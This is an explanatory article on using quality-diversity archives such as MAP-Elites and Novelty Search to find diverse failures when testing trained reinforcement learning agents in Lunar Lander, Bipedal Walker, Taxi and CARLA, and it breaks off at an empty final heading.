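# Quality-diversity archives for covering the state space when testing reinforcement learning agents

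## Testing a trained policy and what coverage can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have trained agents this way to play games, control robots and drive cars. Before relying on such an agent, they need to test it by starting it in many different situations and watching where it fails.

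A quality-diversity archive is one way to choose and organise those situations. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, which searches for good solutions by altering earlier ones and keeping the better results. The archive is usually a grid. Each test goes into a box according to the kind of situation or behaviour it produces, and each box keeps only its most demanding test. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) were the first to treat the testing of trained agents as a quality-diversity search, in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. They criticised earlier methods for maximising the number of failures, whether or not the failures differed from one another.

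### The parts of a test

Lunar Lander, a small simulation in which a spacecraft has to land safely on the Moon, illustrates the basic terms a tester needs. The *state* is the situation at one moment. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the official page for the simulation, lists eight numbers that describe it: two for position, two for velocity, the craft's angle, how fast it is turning, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The *action* is what the agent does next, which can be firing the main engine, firing the left or right thruster, or doing nothing. After each step the simulation returns a *reward*, which rises as the craft gets nearer to the pad, slower and more level, and drops a little whenever an engine fires. A crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100.

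The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Formally, it is a function π from states to actions, often implemented as a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, Σ γ^(t−1) r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Testing begins after training, when the policy no longer changes. As Gross, Mazouni and colleagues point out in *Gimitest* (2026), the observation may leave out part of the state. In Lunar Lander, for example, the shape of the ground around the pad can vary, but none of the eight numbers the agent observes describes it.

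An *episode* is one run, from the start until the lander crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. A *test case* fixes how the episode starts. The lander always starts at the top centre of the screen with a push in some direction, so only the push and the ground can differ. Mazouni and colleagues also fix the random seed, the number that determines all the simulation's chance events. This keeps the ground the same, so a test case consists of just the sideways and vertical forces of the push, each between −1,000 and 1,000.

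The *oracle* is the rule that decides whether a finished episode passes or fails. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a pair x = (s₀, key), a starting state and a random key. Running policy π on the test case produces a trajectory τ = exec(x, π), the record of every state, action and reward. The oracle O(x, π) checks the trajectory and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. If the policy always takes its most likely action, the same test gives the same result every time.

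A test oracle differs from the reward. Mazouni and colleagues fail a lander only if it crashes into the ground or flies off the screen. The Farama Foundation counts an episode as solved only if it scores at least 200 points, so a slow and wasteful landing worth 150 points would pass the test but not count as solved.

Three other environments, or simulated tasks, come up often. In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot with four motorised joints has to cross a course without its body touching the ground (Farama Foundation, *Bipedal Walker*). In Taxi, the agent drives around a grid map, picks up a passenger and drops them off at the right place. It fails if it hits a wall or makes an illegal move, such as dropping off a passenger it never collected. CARLA, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017), is an open-source simulator of city driving.

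Studies use different oracles for CARLA, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which oracle was used. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) counts a collision as a failure. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) also counts it as a failure if the car doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps.

### Why nobody can run every test

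The standard Taxi map is small enough to test from every possible start. Farama Foundation's *Taxi* gives 300 starts, since the taxi can begin on any of 25 squares, the passenger can wait at any of four places, and the destination can be any of the other three. Mazouni and colleagues enlarged the map from 5 × 5 squares to 18 × 13 to rule out simple enumeration.

In the version of Bipedal Walker that testers use, the course has 15 slots, and each slot holds flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump, so there are 4^15 = 1,073,741,824 possible courses. Kang and colleagues ran about 445,000 random tests in 12 hours. At that rate, testing every course would take a little over three years, and testers would have to start again each time they retrained the agent.

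CARLA has too many possible tests to run them all, however long one is willing to wait. A test in the same study is a list of 66 numbers covering the route, the weather, the car's own starting state and the positions of other vehicles. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^66 tests, or about 7 × 10^19. Random testing ran 2,377 tests in 12 hours, and at that rate the full set would take about 40 trillion years. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rules out exhaustive testing for the same two reasons: there are too many configurations to list, and a single simulated run can last tens of seconds.

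Lunar Lander comes closest to being tested exhaustively, because its tests have only two dimensions. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) ran one trained policy from 4 million starting pushes, spaced about one unit of force apart in each direction. This gave a nearly complete map of which pushes lead that policy to fail on one fixed shape of the ground.

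### What a failure count hides

The policy failed from about 0.5% of those starts, or roughly 20,000. A *failure* is one episode that the oracle rejects, and a *fault* is the defect in the policy that causes it. One fault can cause many failures, so the policy may have far fewer than 20,000 faults. (Many papers write "fault" or "bug" for a failing test, so their fault counts are usually failure counts.) On the map, the failing starts cluster together, most visibly in one corner of the square. Neighbouring starts there differ by one unit of force on a scale of 2,000 and may lead to almost identical flights. If the policy fires its main engine too late whenever the craft falls fast, that one fault could account for thousands of points on the map. A tester who found only the dense corner could report a huge number of failures and know nothing about the rest of the square.

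Kang and colleagues compared several testing tools on CARLA and grouped the crashes by how the car had moved. MDPFuzz, built by Pang and colleagues, found the most crashes, averaging 291 against 157 for random testing. But its crashes fell into only 2.0 groups, compared with 6.2 for random testing. The real gap may be wider, because the score used to choose the number of groups is undefined for fewer than two, so two was the lowest possible result.

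Grouping trajectories is a substitute for finding faults, because a neural network has no faulty line of code to point at. There is some evidence that this works, but it is only illustrative. Kang and colleagues looked closely at four falls in Bipedal Walker, two from each of two groups. In one group the robot lost its support while moving slowly and fell forwards. In the other it leaned back, failed to recover and fell backwards. A coarse grouping could also merge two faults into one. For example, a car might hit the same obstacle from two nearly identical starts, once because it misjudged the gap and once because it reacted late.

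A policy can fail a test without being at fault. For example, a push can be so strong that the lander leaves the screen whatever its engines do. A test case is *solvable* if some sequence of actions from its start passes the oracle. Betten and colleagues note that an unsolvable test can't measure a policy's quality, since even the best possible policy would fail it. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash as a bug only when the start is valid and an optimal policy would have avoided the crash. They try to design tests where avoiding a crash is always possible. The CARLA car starts at rest, so it can always stay put, and the Bipedal Walker course has flat ground between any two hurdles.

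Without such an argument, testers look for another policy that passes the test. Betten and colleagues tried this on four small arcade games and confirmed that about 40% to 90% of the generated tests could be passed, depending on the game and the generator. The rest may be impossible or just very hard, and the failures alone do not show which. The same doubt applies to the 20,000 failing starts in Lunar Lander. The push to the right and downwards is strongest in the dense corner of the map, which is roughly where one would expect impossible starts, if there are any.

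### Three things called coverage

If the number of failures is a poor measure of a test suite, the obvious alternative is its coverage. But writers on the subject use "coverage" for at least three different quantities.

Coverage can mean the share of possible inputs that the tester has tried. For Lunar Lander, this is how much of the two-dimensional range of possible pushes the tests cover.

Another is *state coverage*, the share of the environment's states that the policy passes through during the tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists several ways to measure it, including the share of all state-action pairs that the tests exercise and the share of equal slices of the state space that they reach. Slicing like this is hard to avoid when states are continuous, because two flights almost never pass through exactly the same eight state values. Betten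 and colleagues, whose arcade games have simpler screens, count distinct observations.

The third is *archive coverage*, the number of cells that the tests fill in a grid of behaviours. For Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues use a 50 × 50 grid whose axes are the lander's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground.

(Work on neural networks adds neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, though *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study of the game Mountain Car in which high neuron coverage did not go with high reward.)

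An invented example shows how much these can differ. Four Lunar Lander tests are identical except for the sideways push. The pushes fall into bands 100 units wide, the states into small regions, and the landings into groups by position and speed. The last three columns are running totals.

| Test | Sideways push | What the lander does | Input bands tried | State regions visited | Behaviour cells filled |
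|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Drops straight down, lands softly on the pad | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| B | 620 | Swings far to the right, returns, lands softly on the pad | 2 | 55 | 1 |
| C | 640 | Swings far to the right, returns too late, hits the ground hard beside the pad | 2 | 58 | 2 |
| D | −60 | Corrects itself at once and follows A's path down | 3 | 59 | 2 |

Test B nearly doubles the states visited but fills no new cell, because its landing is the same as A's. Test C fills a new cell, although its push is almost the same as B's and most of its flight repeats B's. Test D covers a new band of inputs but adds almost nothing to the states visited or the cells filled.

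Real tools diverge in the same way. Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes each tool found on Bipedal Walker, once by input and once by behaviour. Crashes from SeqDivFuzz, a tool that cuts short any run resembling earlier ones, fell into 8.0 input groups but 2.0 behaviour groups. Crashes from QDFuzz, their name for the archive method of Mazouni and colleagues, fell into 2.0 input groups and 16.4 behaviour groups. SeqDivFuzz found only 97 crashes, against more than 7,000 for QDFuzz, which may partly explain its low behaviour figure, but those 97 crashes still covered more input groups than QDFuzz's did.

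Tests that fill more cells of a behaviour grid can still end in less varied states. In Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues found that archive search filled many more cells with failing tests than random testing did, but the final states of those failures were up to 30% closer together. They attribute this to the grid recording only the first contact with the ground. The lander touches down in many places and at many speeds, then slides towards the pad and hits the same edge of the landscape, so failures in different cells end in similar states.

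A quality-diversity archive uses the grid of behaviours to avoid storing many near-identical failures. The tester chooses a *descriptor*, a few numbers such as landing position and landing speed, and divides their range into cells. A new test enters the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or if the test is harder than the one already there, in which case it replaces that one. "Harder" can mean, for instance, that the policy earned less reward. A thousand crashes at the same spot and speed then leave a single test in the archive, and a different sort of crash gets its own cell even if it happened only once.

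## How an archive of test cases is filled

Researchers in evolutionary computation built the first quality-diversity archives to collect many different robot controllers or body designs, each as good as possible of its kind, and sorted them into a grid. Mazouni and colleagues kept the grid and the search that fills it, but stored test cases in the grid instead.

### Searching for novelty

An evolutionary algorithm normally scores each candidate solution in its population by its progress towards a goal. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) argued that such a score can lead the search into a dead end.

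A maze experiment showed this. A small neural network steers a simulated robot, which has 400 time steps to get from a start to a goal, and the ordinary score is how close to the goal it finishes. The harder of the two mazes has dead ends close to the goal. A robot stuck in one of them scores well, while the route to the goal passes through places that score much worse. The search that used this score found a successful robot in three of 40 runs, compared with four of 40 when scores were assigned at random.

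Their alternative, Novelty Search, drops the goal from the score altogether. It describes each robot by where it ends up, and scores it by how far that is from where other robots ended up. The novelty of a robot x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i), with i running from 1 to k

Here μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the difference in behaviour, which in the maze is the straight-line distance between two end points. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they first appeared. A robot joins the archive if its ρ is above a threshold, which rises when many robots join and falls when none do. With this score instead of the old one, the same algorithm solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs.

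Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give a second example that is closer to testing. A two-legged robot is learning to walk, and its first attempts all end in a fall. A score based on distance may favour the robot that falls furthest forward, which is a poor start for walking. Novelty Search rewards any new way of falling. Once it has found the ways to fall immediately, only a robot that stays upright for a while counts as new. A tester who wants a collection of falls can stop the search before that point.

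Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that once Novelty Search has found a solution, nothing pushes it to find a better one of the same kind. For example, a second robot that reaches the same spot by a quicker route does not count as novel. A test archive filled this way would therefore keep the first test that produced a certain behaviour, even if a later one produced it in a more dangerous form.

### One elite per cell

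Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, brought the score back but limited what it compares. Their algorithm is called MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few descriptors, such as its height and weight. MAP-Elites cuts the range of each descriptor into intervals, which gives a grid, and then looks for the fastest robot that is tall and heavy, the fastest that is tall and light, and so on. In symbols, the goal is to find, for every descriptor value b in the descriptor space B,

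x*_b = argmax f(x) over all x with b(x) = b

where f(x) is the score of solution x and b(x) is its descriptor. On a grid, the condition b(x) = b means that x falls in the cell in question. The solution x*_b is the best possible one for that cell. The algorithm can only hold the best one it has found so far, and that is the cell's elite.

The condition ensures that each solution competes only with others of its kind. If all solutions competed on speed, the collection would lose the slow kinds, including the best examples of them. The same problem arises with tests. A lander that hits the ground at full speed nearly always earns less reward than one that touches down gently and then tips over, so a single ranking by difficulty would fill up with the first kind of crash and leave out the second.

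MAP-Elites starts by generating random solutions and putting each into its cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the elite there, and measures the copy's score and descriptor. If the cell matching that descriptor is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution, the algorithm puts the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy.

It is usually impossible to pick an empty cell and fill it directly, because nobody can work backwards from a descriptor to a solution that has it. An engineer can ask for a robot that uses a certain amount of energy per metre, but only finds out how much a given design uses by running it. Similarly, a tester can't tell which push will make the lander touch down at a given place and speed without running the episode. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if one could move through the descriptor space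 directly.

Altering earlier solutions helps to reach the rare cells. If most random solutions fall in the middle of the grid, random sampling will hardly ever reach a corner, but altered copies can get there in small steps, each starting from the last cell filled. Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks with a grid of 512 × 512 cells and 20 runs per method. MAP-Elites filled the most cells. Random sampling came second, ahead of a conventional evolutionary algorithm and a version of Novelty Search that also compares each solution's performance with its neighbours'. They posted the paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo its experiments. Their results suggest that random sampling can cover a grid reasonably well, and that a search that concentrates on the highest scores can do worse.

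They also traced the ancestry of the elites. Most had a parent nearby in the grid, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. Over many generations, however, the lineages passed through distant regions. An elite in one cell can therefore lead to elites in cells far away, which is a reason to fill the whole grid in one search rather than run a separate search for each cell.

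Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons why some cells stay empty: either no solution has the cell's descriptor, or the search missed one that does. The grid alone doesn't show which reason applies.

### Evolving the start and leaving the policy alone

In most robotics work of this kind, x is a policy. The search alters the policy while the environment stays the same, and the archive collects many policies that do the task in different ways. Mazouni and colleagues instead keep a trained policy fixed and search over starting situations. Here x is a test case, and each cell of the archive holds a situation that makes the same policy behave in a certain way.

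Mazouni and colleagues describe a test by what the policy does from its starting situation, because the situation itself, such as a push of 600 units to the right, has no behaviour. This let them borrow descriptors from work on evolving policies. For Lunar Lander, they use landing position and speed, which come from a tutorial on finding different ways to land the craft.

When the search can alter the policy, it can look for one that lands in almost any way. A tester has one fixed policy, and if that policy corrects nearly every push and lands gently on the pad, most of the grid will be out of reach from any start. The number of cells a test suite fills therefore depends on the policy as well as the search.

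For the search itself they followed Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, who showed that MAP-Elites and Novelty Search with local competition are two settings of the same general algorithm. One setting is the container, meaning the way the collection stores its members and decides whom to admit. The other is the rule for choosing which members to alter next. After a first batch of random tests, the loop for testing a policy runs like this:

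1. Select some test cases from the archive to serve as parents.
2. Alter a copy of each. In Lunar Lander the two forces of the push change slightly, in Bipedal Walker at least one of the 15 obstacles changes, and in Taxi one number goes up or down by one, so that the taxi might start on the next square.
3. Run the policy from each new start and record three things: the descriptor, the score and the oracle's verdict.
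4. Insert the new test in the archive or discard it, depending on what is already there.

The loop ends when the testers have used up their budget of episodes. They then pick out the tests in the archive that the oracle marked as failures. Mazouni and colleagues changed only the third step of the general algorithm. They need to be able to set the starting state and the random seed, but they don't need to see inside the policy or the simulator.

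Cully and Demiris note that the quality-diversity loop becomes random sampling if the selection step ignores the archive and produces new random solutions every time. A tester can therefore sort random tests into the same grid afterwards and compare random testing with quality-diversity search cell by cell.

### Why the score is the reward

Mazouni and colleagues decided against scoring a test by whether the policy fails it, because a yes or no carries too little information. On the map of 4 million Lunar Lander starts, about 0.5% failed, so two starts picked at random would tie about 99% of the time, and the score would give no basis for preferring either. A lander that came down hard and only just survived would score the same as one that landed gently on the pad.

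They instead minimise the total reward of the episode, which amounts to setting f(x) in the formula above to minus the total reward. The best test in a cell is then the one on which the policy earned the least reward. Unlike the pass/fail verdict, the reward changes gradually, so even among tests the policy passes, the search can identify slightly harder ones and build on them.

This works as long as a low reward means that the policy is close to failing, which is only partly true in Lunar Lander. The reward goes down when the craft is fast or tilted, which are signs of danger. But according to the Farama Foundation, it also goes down by 0.3 points for every frame in which the main engine fires. A landing that uses the main engine a lot can still be safe, but the search treats both kinds of low reward alike.

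### Five landings on a 50 × 50 grid

An invented example with five tests shows the bookkeeping. Let the first axis of the grid be the horizontal position p at first contact, from −1 to 1, and the second the vertical speed v, from −3 to 0, with negative numbers for downward movement. With 50 intervals on each axis, a cell is 2/50 = 0.04 wide and 3/50 = 0.06 high. Counting from zero, the cell (i, j) of a test is

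i = ⌊(p + 1) / 0.04⌋ and j = ⌊(v + 3) / 0.06⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. (A value exactly at the upper end of its range goes into the last cell, number 49.) Test 1 touches down at p = 0.03 with v = −0.25. That gives 1.03 / 0.04 = 25.75 and 2.75 / 0.06 = 45.83, so it belongs in cell (25, 45).

| Test | Push (sideways, vertical) | p | v | Cell | Total reward | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
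| 1, random | 50, −100 | 0.03 | −0.25 | (25, 45) | 240 | pass | enters an empty cell |
| 2, random | 620, −300 | 0.33 | −0.65 | (33, 39) | 16 | fail | enters an empty cell |
| 3, random | −840, −700 | −0.51 | −1.63 | (12, 22) | −95 | fail | enters an empty cell |
| 4, altered copy of 1 | 38, −85 | 0.02 | −0.27 | (25, 45) | 251 | pass | discarded |
| 5, altered copy of 2 | 655, −280 | 0.34 | −0.62 | (33, 39) | 10 | pass | replaces test 2 |

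In test 4, the agent lands in almost the same way as in the parent test, so both tests belong in the same cell. The agent scores higher in test 4, which makes it the easier test, so the archive discards it. Test 5 also belongs in its parent's cell, but the agent scores 6 points lower than in the parent test, so test 5 replaces its parent.

The problem with the rule of lowest reward is that it treats test 5, a safe landing, as harder than test 2, a crash. In test 2 the lander touches the ground at a moderate speed, tips over and hits the ground with its body. It gains 140 points for approaching the pad, slowing down and levelling out, but loses 24 for firing the main engine for 80 frames and 100 for the crash, which leaves 16. In test 5 the lander first touches the ground at nearly the same place and speed, bounces, and then hovers for a long time before it settles. It gains 150 points on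 the way and 100 for landing safely, but loses 240 for firing the main engine for 800 frames, which leaves 10.

At the end the archive holds tests 1, 3 and 5. A tester who looks there for failures will find only test 3, although the policy crashed twice. The simplest remedy is to write every failing test to a separate log as soon as it fails. Mazouni and colleagues describe picking the failures out of the finished archive, but in their experiment they track how many distinct failures each method has found over time. They also count a cell as failing if at least one failing test fell into it. The number of failures and the number of failing cells are both easy to get from a log, but can come out too low if taken from the final archive alone.

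A log corrects the count but doesn't change the search, because test 2 can still no longer be chosen as a parent. That does little harm in this example, since test 5 starts from a very similar push and its altered copies may well crash. A tester could avoid the problem by ranking any failure above any pass and comparing rewards only when two tests have the same verdict.

### Cells or neighbours

Mazouni and colleagues tried their idea with MAP-Elites and with Novelty Search, which define similarity between tests differently. MAP-Elites uses cell borders that are fixed before the search starts. The grid above has a border at p = 0.32, so landings at 0.319 and 0.321 with the same vertical speed go into different cells, while landings at 0.281 and 0.319, which are farther apart, share a cell and have to compete. The user also has to choose the range and the number of cells in advance. Cully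 and Demiris see this as the grid's main drawback, because a poor choice is hard to correct later.

Novelty Search needs only a way to measure the distance between two behaviours, not borders. Whether a test counts as new therefore depends on what the search has already found, and near-duplicates can enter the archive because the distance is averaged over several neighbours. Mazouni and colleagues averaged over three neighbours and set the threshold for Lunar Lander at 0.005. If a new test is 0.0001 away from one archived test and 0.010 and 0.011 away from the next two, its average distance is about 0.007, so it enters the archive even though it is nearly identical to the first.

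Cully and Demiris describe another problem, which they call erosion, in archives without cells. If a new solution can replace its nearest neighbour whenever it is better, solutions nearer the middle of the collection gradually replace those at the edge, and the collection shrinks. To counter this, they add a new solution automatically only if it is more than a set distance from its nearest neighbour. A closer solution can at most replace that neighbour, and only if it is far enough from the second nearest and its gain in quality or novelty makes up for any loss in the other. A grid doesn't have this problem, because a new test can only replace the one in its own cell.

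The grid also takes less computation to maintain. MAP-Elites looks up one cell for each new solution, while Novelty Search must repeatedly find nearest neighbours in a growing archive. This difference probably matters less in testing, since running the simulator usually takes far longer than either operation.

A weakness of basic MAP-Elites is that it picks parents uniformly, so each elite is picked less often as the archive fills up. With 1,000 occupied cells and 4,000 tests left to run, each elite gets about four more altered copies, whether or not its earlier ones entered the archive. Cully and Demiris propose a "curiosity score" that goes up by 1 when a solution's altered copy enters the archive and down by 0.5 when it doesn't, and they pick parents with high scores more often. In their experiments, this did better than the other selection rules. Mazouni and colleagues wanted to see whether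 the basic idea worked, and they chose MAP-Elites partly because it is simple.

### What 5,000 tests found

They compared the methods on Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and the enlarged Taxi map. The policies for Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker came from a public collection of trained models, and they trained the Taxi policy themselves. Each method could run 5,000 tests. MAP-Elites spent its first 1,000 on random starts, and Novelty Search used a population of 100 for 50 rounds. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds and reported the medians. The results below are relative to random testing with the same number of tests.

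| | Bipedal Walker | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, MAP-Elites | +30% | up to +206% | up to +12% |
| Failures, Novelty Search | +56% | up to +152% | −23% |
| Cells filled, MAP-Elites | about +8% | +14% | +7% |
| Cells filled, Novelty Search | about the same | up to +20% | about the same |
| Cells with a failure, MAP-Elites | no clear difference | +189% | no clear difference |
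| Cells with a failure, Novelty Search | no clear difference | +138% | no clear difference |

MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing in all three environments. Mazouni and colleagues had expected that a search for variety would at best keep up with the other methods, so this was a better result than they had hoped for. (MDPFuzz, the fuzzer they also ran, clearly beat random testing only on Bipedal Walker, and in a later replication Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the part of it that tracks unvisited states doesn't lead to more failures.)

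The gain on Lunar Lander is larger than it looks, because a fifth of the tests MAP-Elites ran were random. If the 206% gain holds at the end of the run, the 4,000 evolved tests must have failed about 3.6 times as often as random ones. The number of failures may still be small. If failures were as rare here as on the map of 4 million starts, 5,000 random tests would find about 25, and MAP-Elites about 77.

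Novelty Search is harder to judge because its results were less consistent. It had the best result on Bipedal Walker but did worse than MAP-Elites on Taxi, and its results on Lunar Lander varied a lot between seeds. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that it depends too much on its first population. They recommend MAP-Elites as the steadier choice and attribute its steadiness to its use of the reward. The Bipedal Walker result does not fit that explanation well, since Novelty Search ignores the reward and still found more failures than MAP-Elites. Its performance on that task also depends heavily on the choice of descriptors.

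The evidence that MAP-Elites finds more varied failures than random testing is weaker than the evidence that it finds more failures. It comes from Lunar Lander, where MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures, spread over almost three times as many cells. On Bipedal Walker it found 30% more failures but reached about the same number of failing cells. Either the extra failures mostly repeated behaviours already in the grid, or random testing had already reached nearly every cell in which this policy can fail. The totals don't show which. On Taxi, the additional failures also didn't clearly increase the number of failing cells.

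Even on Lunar Lander, the final states of the failures found by the archive methods were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing, measured by the average distance to the three nearest neighbours. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that this is because the lander repeatedly collided with the same edge of the landscape, but they don't report having checked the flights.

They don't discuss a simpler explanation, which is that the distance to the nearest neighbours depends on the number of points. If n points are spread evenly over a region with d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to n^(−1/d). With 3.06 times as many failures, it would shrink by 43% in two dimensions and by 31% in three, even if the failures were just as varied. A lander's final state has eight numbers, but many of them hardly vary once the craft has hit the ground, so an effective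 dimension of two or three is plausible. Comparing equally large random samples of failures from each method would show how much of the 30% difference remains.

The other two environments gave mixed results on this measure. On Bipedal Walker, the final states of all episodes, passed and failed, were about 7.5% further apart with Novelty Search than with random testing. On Taxi, the archive methods did not clearly differ from random testing across all episodes. They often did better among failures alone, but the size of the gain was unstable.

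All these experiments fixed the random seed, so each start led to exactly one flight, one cell and one verdict. If the seed varied, the same push could land the craft in different cells on different runs, with some runs passing and others failing. Testers would then need a rule for which cell the test belongs in and whether one lucky or unlucky run is enough for it to take that cell. Mazouni and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the seed also hides any failure that occurs only under a different one.

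In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues later extended the method to tests with random outcomes. They ran each test several times and used the runs to build a general-purpose descriptor that needs no knowledge of the task. They again used three environments and two quality-diversity algorithms. The first study had reported finding more failures, but here they claimed only that the archive makes the failures more diverse "without significantly reducing fault discovery".

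## Choosing what the grid measures

By choosing a descriptor, a tester decides in advance which differences between failures matter, because the descriptor determines which tests compete with each other. Suppose two landers touch the ground at the same place and speed, one upright and the other tilted so far that it tips over. On a grid of landing position and speed, they share a cell, and the archive keeps only the one with the lower reward. On a grid of landing position and angle, they go into different cells, and the archive keeps both.

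### One moment or a whole episode

The simplest descriptors record a single event, such as the lander's first contact with the ground. If the craft leaves the screen without landing, Mazouni and colleagues use the last position and speed they observed, so that episode can share a cell with one that ends in a landing at the edge of the screen. For Taxi, they count the actions the agent needs to pick up the passenger and, separately, to drop them off.

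These descriptors are easy to interpret, but they don't always capture much behaviour. If a taxi nearly always takes the shortest route, the starting state determines both counts, and the grid mostly sorts tests by distance. Some grids are designed to measure a feature of the situation instead of behaviour, such as the position of the ball in a ball game.

Bipedal Walker has no decisive moment like a landing, so Mazouni and colleagues averaged each measurement over the episode. They chose six measurements used in earlier work on evolving walkers: the robot's position relative to the goal, the angle of its body, the force at its joints, how often both legs are off the ground, and the angle and speed of its hips. Their main experiment used position and body angle.

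Averaging a robot's tilt over an episode can hide a fall. If a robot walks upright for 380 steps and then topples over during the next 20, with an average tilt of 1 radian over those 20 steps, its mean tilt for the episode is 20/400 = 0.05 radians. A robot that leans forward by 0.05 radians the whole way and finishes the course has the same mean tilt, so only the grid's other axis can separate the two.

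### The distribution of visited states

Two groups proposed descriptors in 2025 that use the whole episode and need no knowledge of the task. Both start from the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, define it for an episode of N steps as

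x(s, a) = E[ (1/N) · Σ 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ], with t running from 0 to N − 1

The term 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so x(s, a) is the expected share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a.

States are usually continuous, so Feiden and Garcke divide the space of states and actions into 501 regions, run the policy once and record the share of steps in each region. A policy that spends 100 of 200 steps in one region, 60 in another and 40 in a third gets the values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with zero for the other 498 regions. An ordinary grid with 501 axes would have too many cells to build, so they scatter 1,001 reference points over the space of possible distributions and assign each solution to the cell of its nearest point.

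They tried this descriptor on four tasks in which the search evolves policies. In Walker 2D, a two-legged robot has to walk, and in Point-Maze, a particle has to get around two walls. The other two tasks use a four-legged robot, the "ant", which has to avoid a U-shaped trap in one and find its way through a maze in the other. The table shows how many of 10 runs solved each task.

| Descriptor | Walker 2D | Point-Maze | Ant-Trap | Ant-Maze |
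|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy measure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Made by hand for the task | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Ten snapshots of the episode | 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Learned by a neural network | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| None (random cell) | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The last row is a control in which the algorithm puts each solution in a random cell, regardless of how the solution behaves. It solved Walker 2D and Ant-Trap every time, so the success rate on those tasks is not evidence for any descriptor. Point-Maze provides the clearest evidence that the choice of descriptor matters, and there the occupancy measure did as well as the hand-designed descriptor.

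Some of the reasoning behind this descriptor doesn't carry over to testing. Feiden and Garcke justify it with a theorem that a policy can be reconstructed from its occupancy measure, but a tester has only one policy, and the tests differ in which states that policy reaches from each start. If the policy always takes the same action in the same state, recording the actions adds little, and the distribution of states would probably be enough.

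The occupancy measure also ignores the order of events and gives every step the same weight. A fall that takes up the last five steps of a 300-step episode changes less than 2% of the distribution, so the failing test could easily share a cell with a passing test that looks the same until the fall.

### Learned descriptors

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, compress the occupancy measure into a few numbers that can serve as the axes of an ordinary grid. They feed each pair of state and action through a long list φ of random cosine functions and average the results over n episodes:

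ψ = (1/n) · Σ_j (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · φ(s_t, a_t)

The inner sum runs over the steps of episode j, and γ is a discount factor. They prove, in a version for independently drawn samples, that with enough samples and enough cosine functions, the distance between two such averages comes close to a standard measure of how far apart the two occupancy measures are. They then find the few directions in which ψ varies most across the archive, weighting solutions with better scores more heavily, and use these as axes. They recompute the axes from time to time as the archive grows.

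Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with hand-made descriptors and with Aurora, which trains an autoencoder (a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct states) and uses the compressed form of an episode's last state as its descriptor. To judge all methods by the same measure, they put each method's solutions into the hand-made grid and added up the elites' scores. On Bipedal Walker, AutoQD reached about 60,900, Aurora 30,000 and the search that used the hand-made grid 18,100. The hand-made descriptors therefore guided the search poorly even when judged on their own grid, although the results come from only three random seeds.

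With Walker2d, another two-legged robot, the hand-made descriptor led to more varied behaviour than AutoQD did. AutoQD's axes seem to have emphasised the feet too much, and the search missed ways of walking in which the robot lifts its legs fully. With HalfCheetah, a running robot, AutoQD found many varied ways of sliding slowly forwards, but they scored badly.

A tester would have to change at least the weights and the discounting. The weights should favour low rewards, because the tester wants axes along which the hard tests differ. The discounting makes failures harder to find, because they usually come at the end of an episode. With γ = 0.99, for example, step 300 counts only about 5% as much as the first step.

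Learned descriptors are also less predictable than these figures suggest. The "learned by a neural network" row in the table of four tasks shows results for a version of Aurora, which solved Ant-Maze in none of 10 runs, while random cells solved it in five. Feiden and Garcke think it needed more computing time, better-chosen input or tuning. Researchers are still looking for descriptors that work on any problem without supervision, as in *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025). For testing, the drawback of all learned descriptors is that their axes have no obvious meaning. If a corner is empty on a grid of landing position and speed, the tester knows that no test produced, say, a fast landing on the far left, but an empty corner on a learned grid is much harder to interpret.

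### How fine the grid should be

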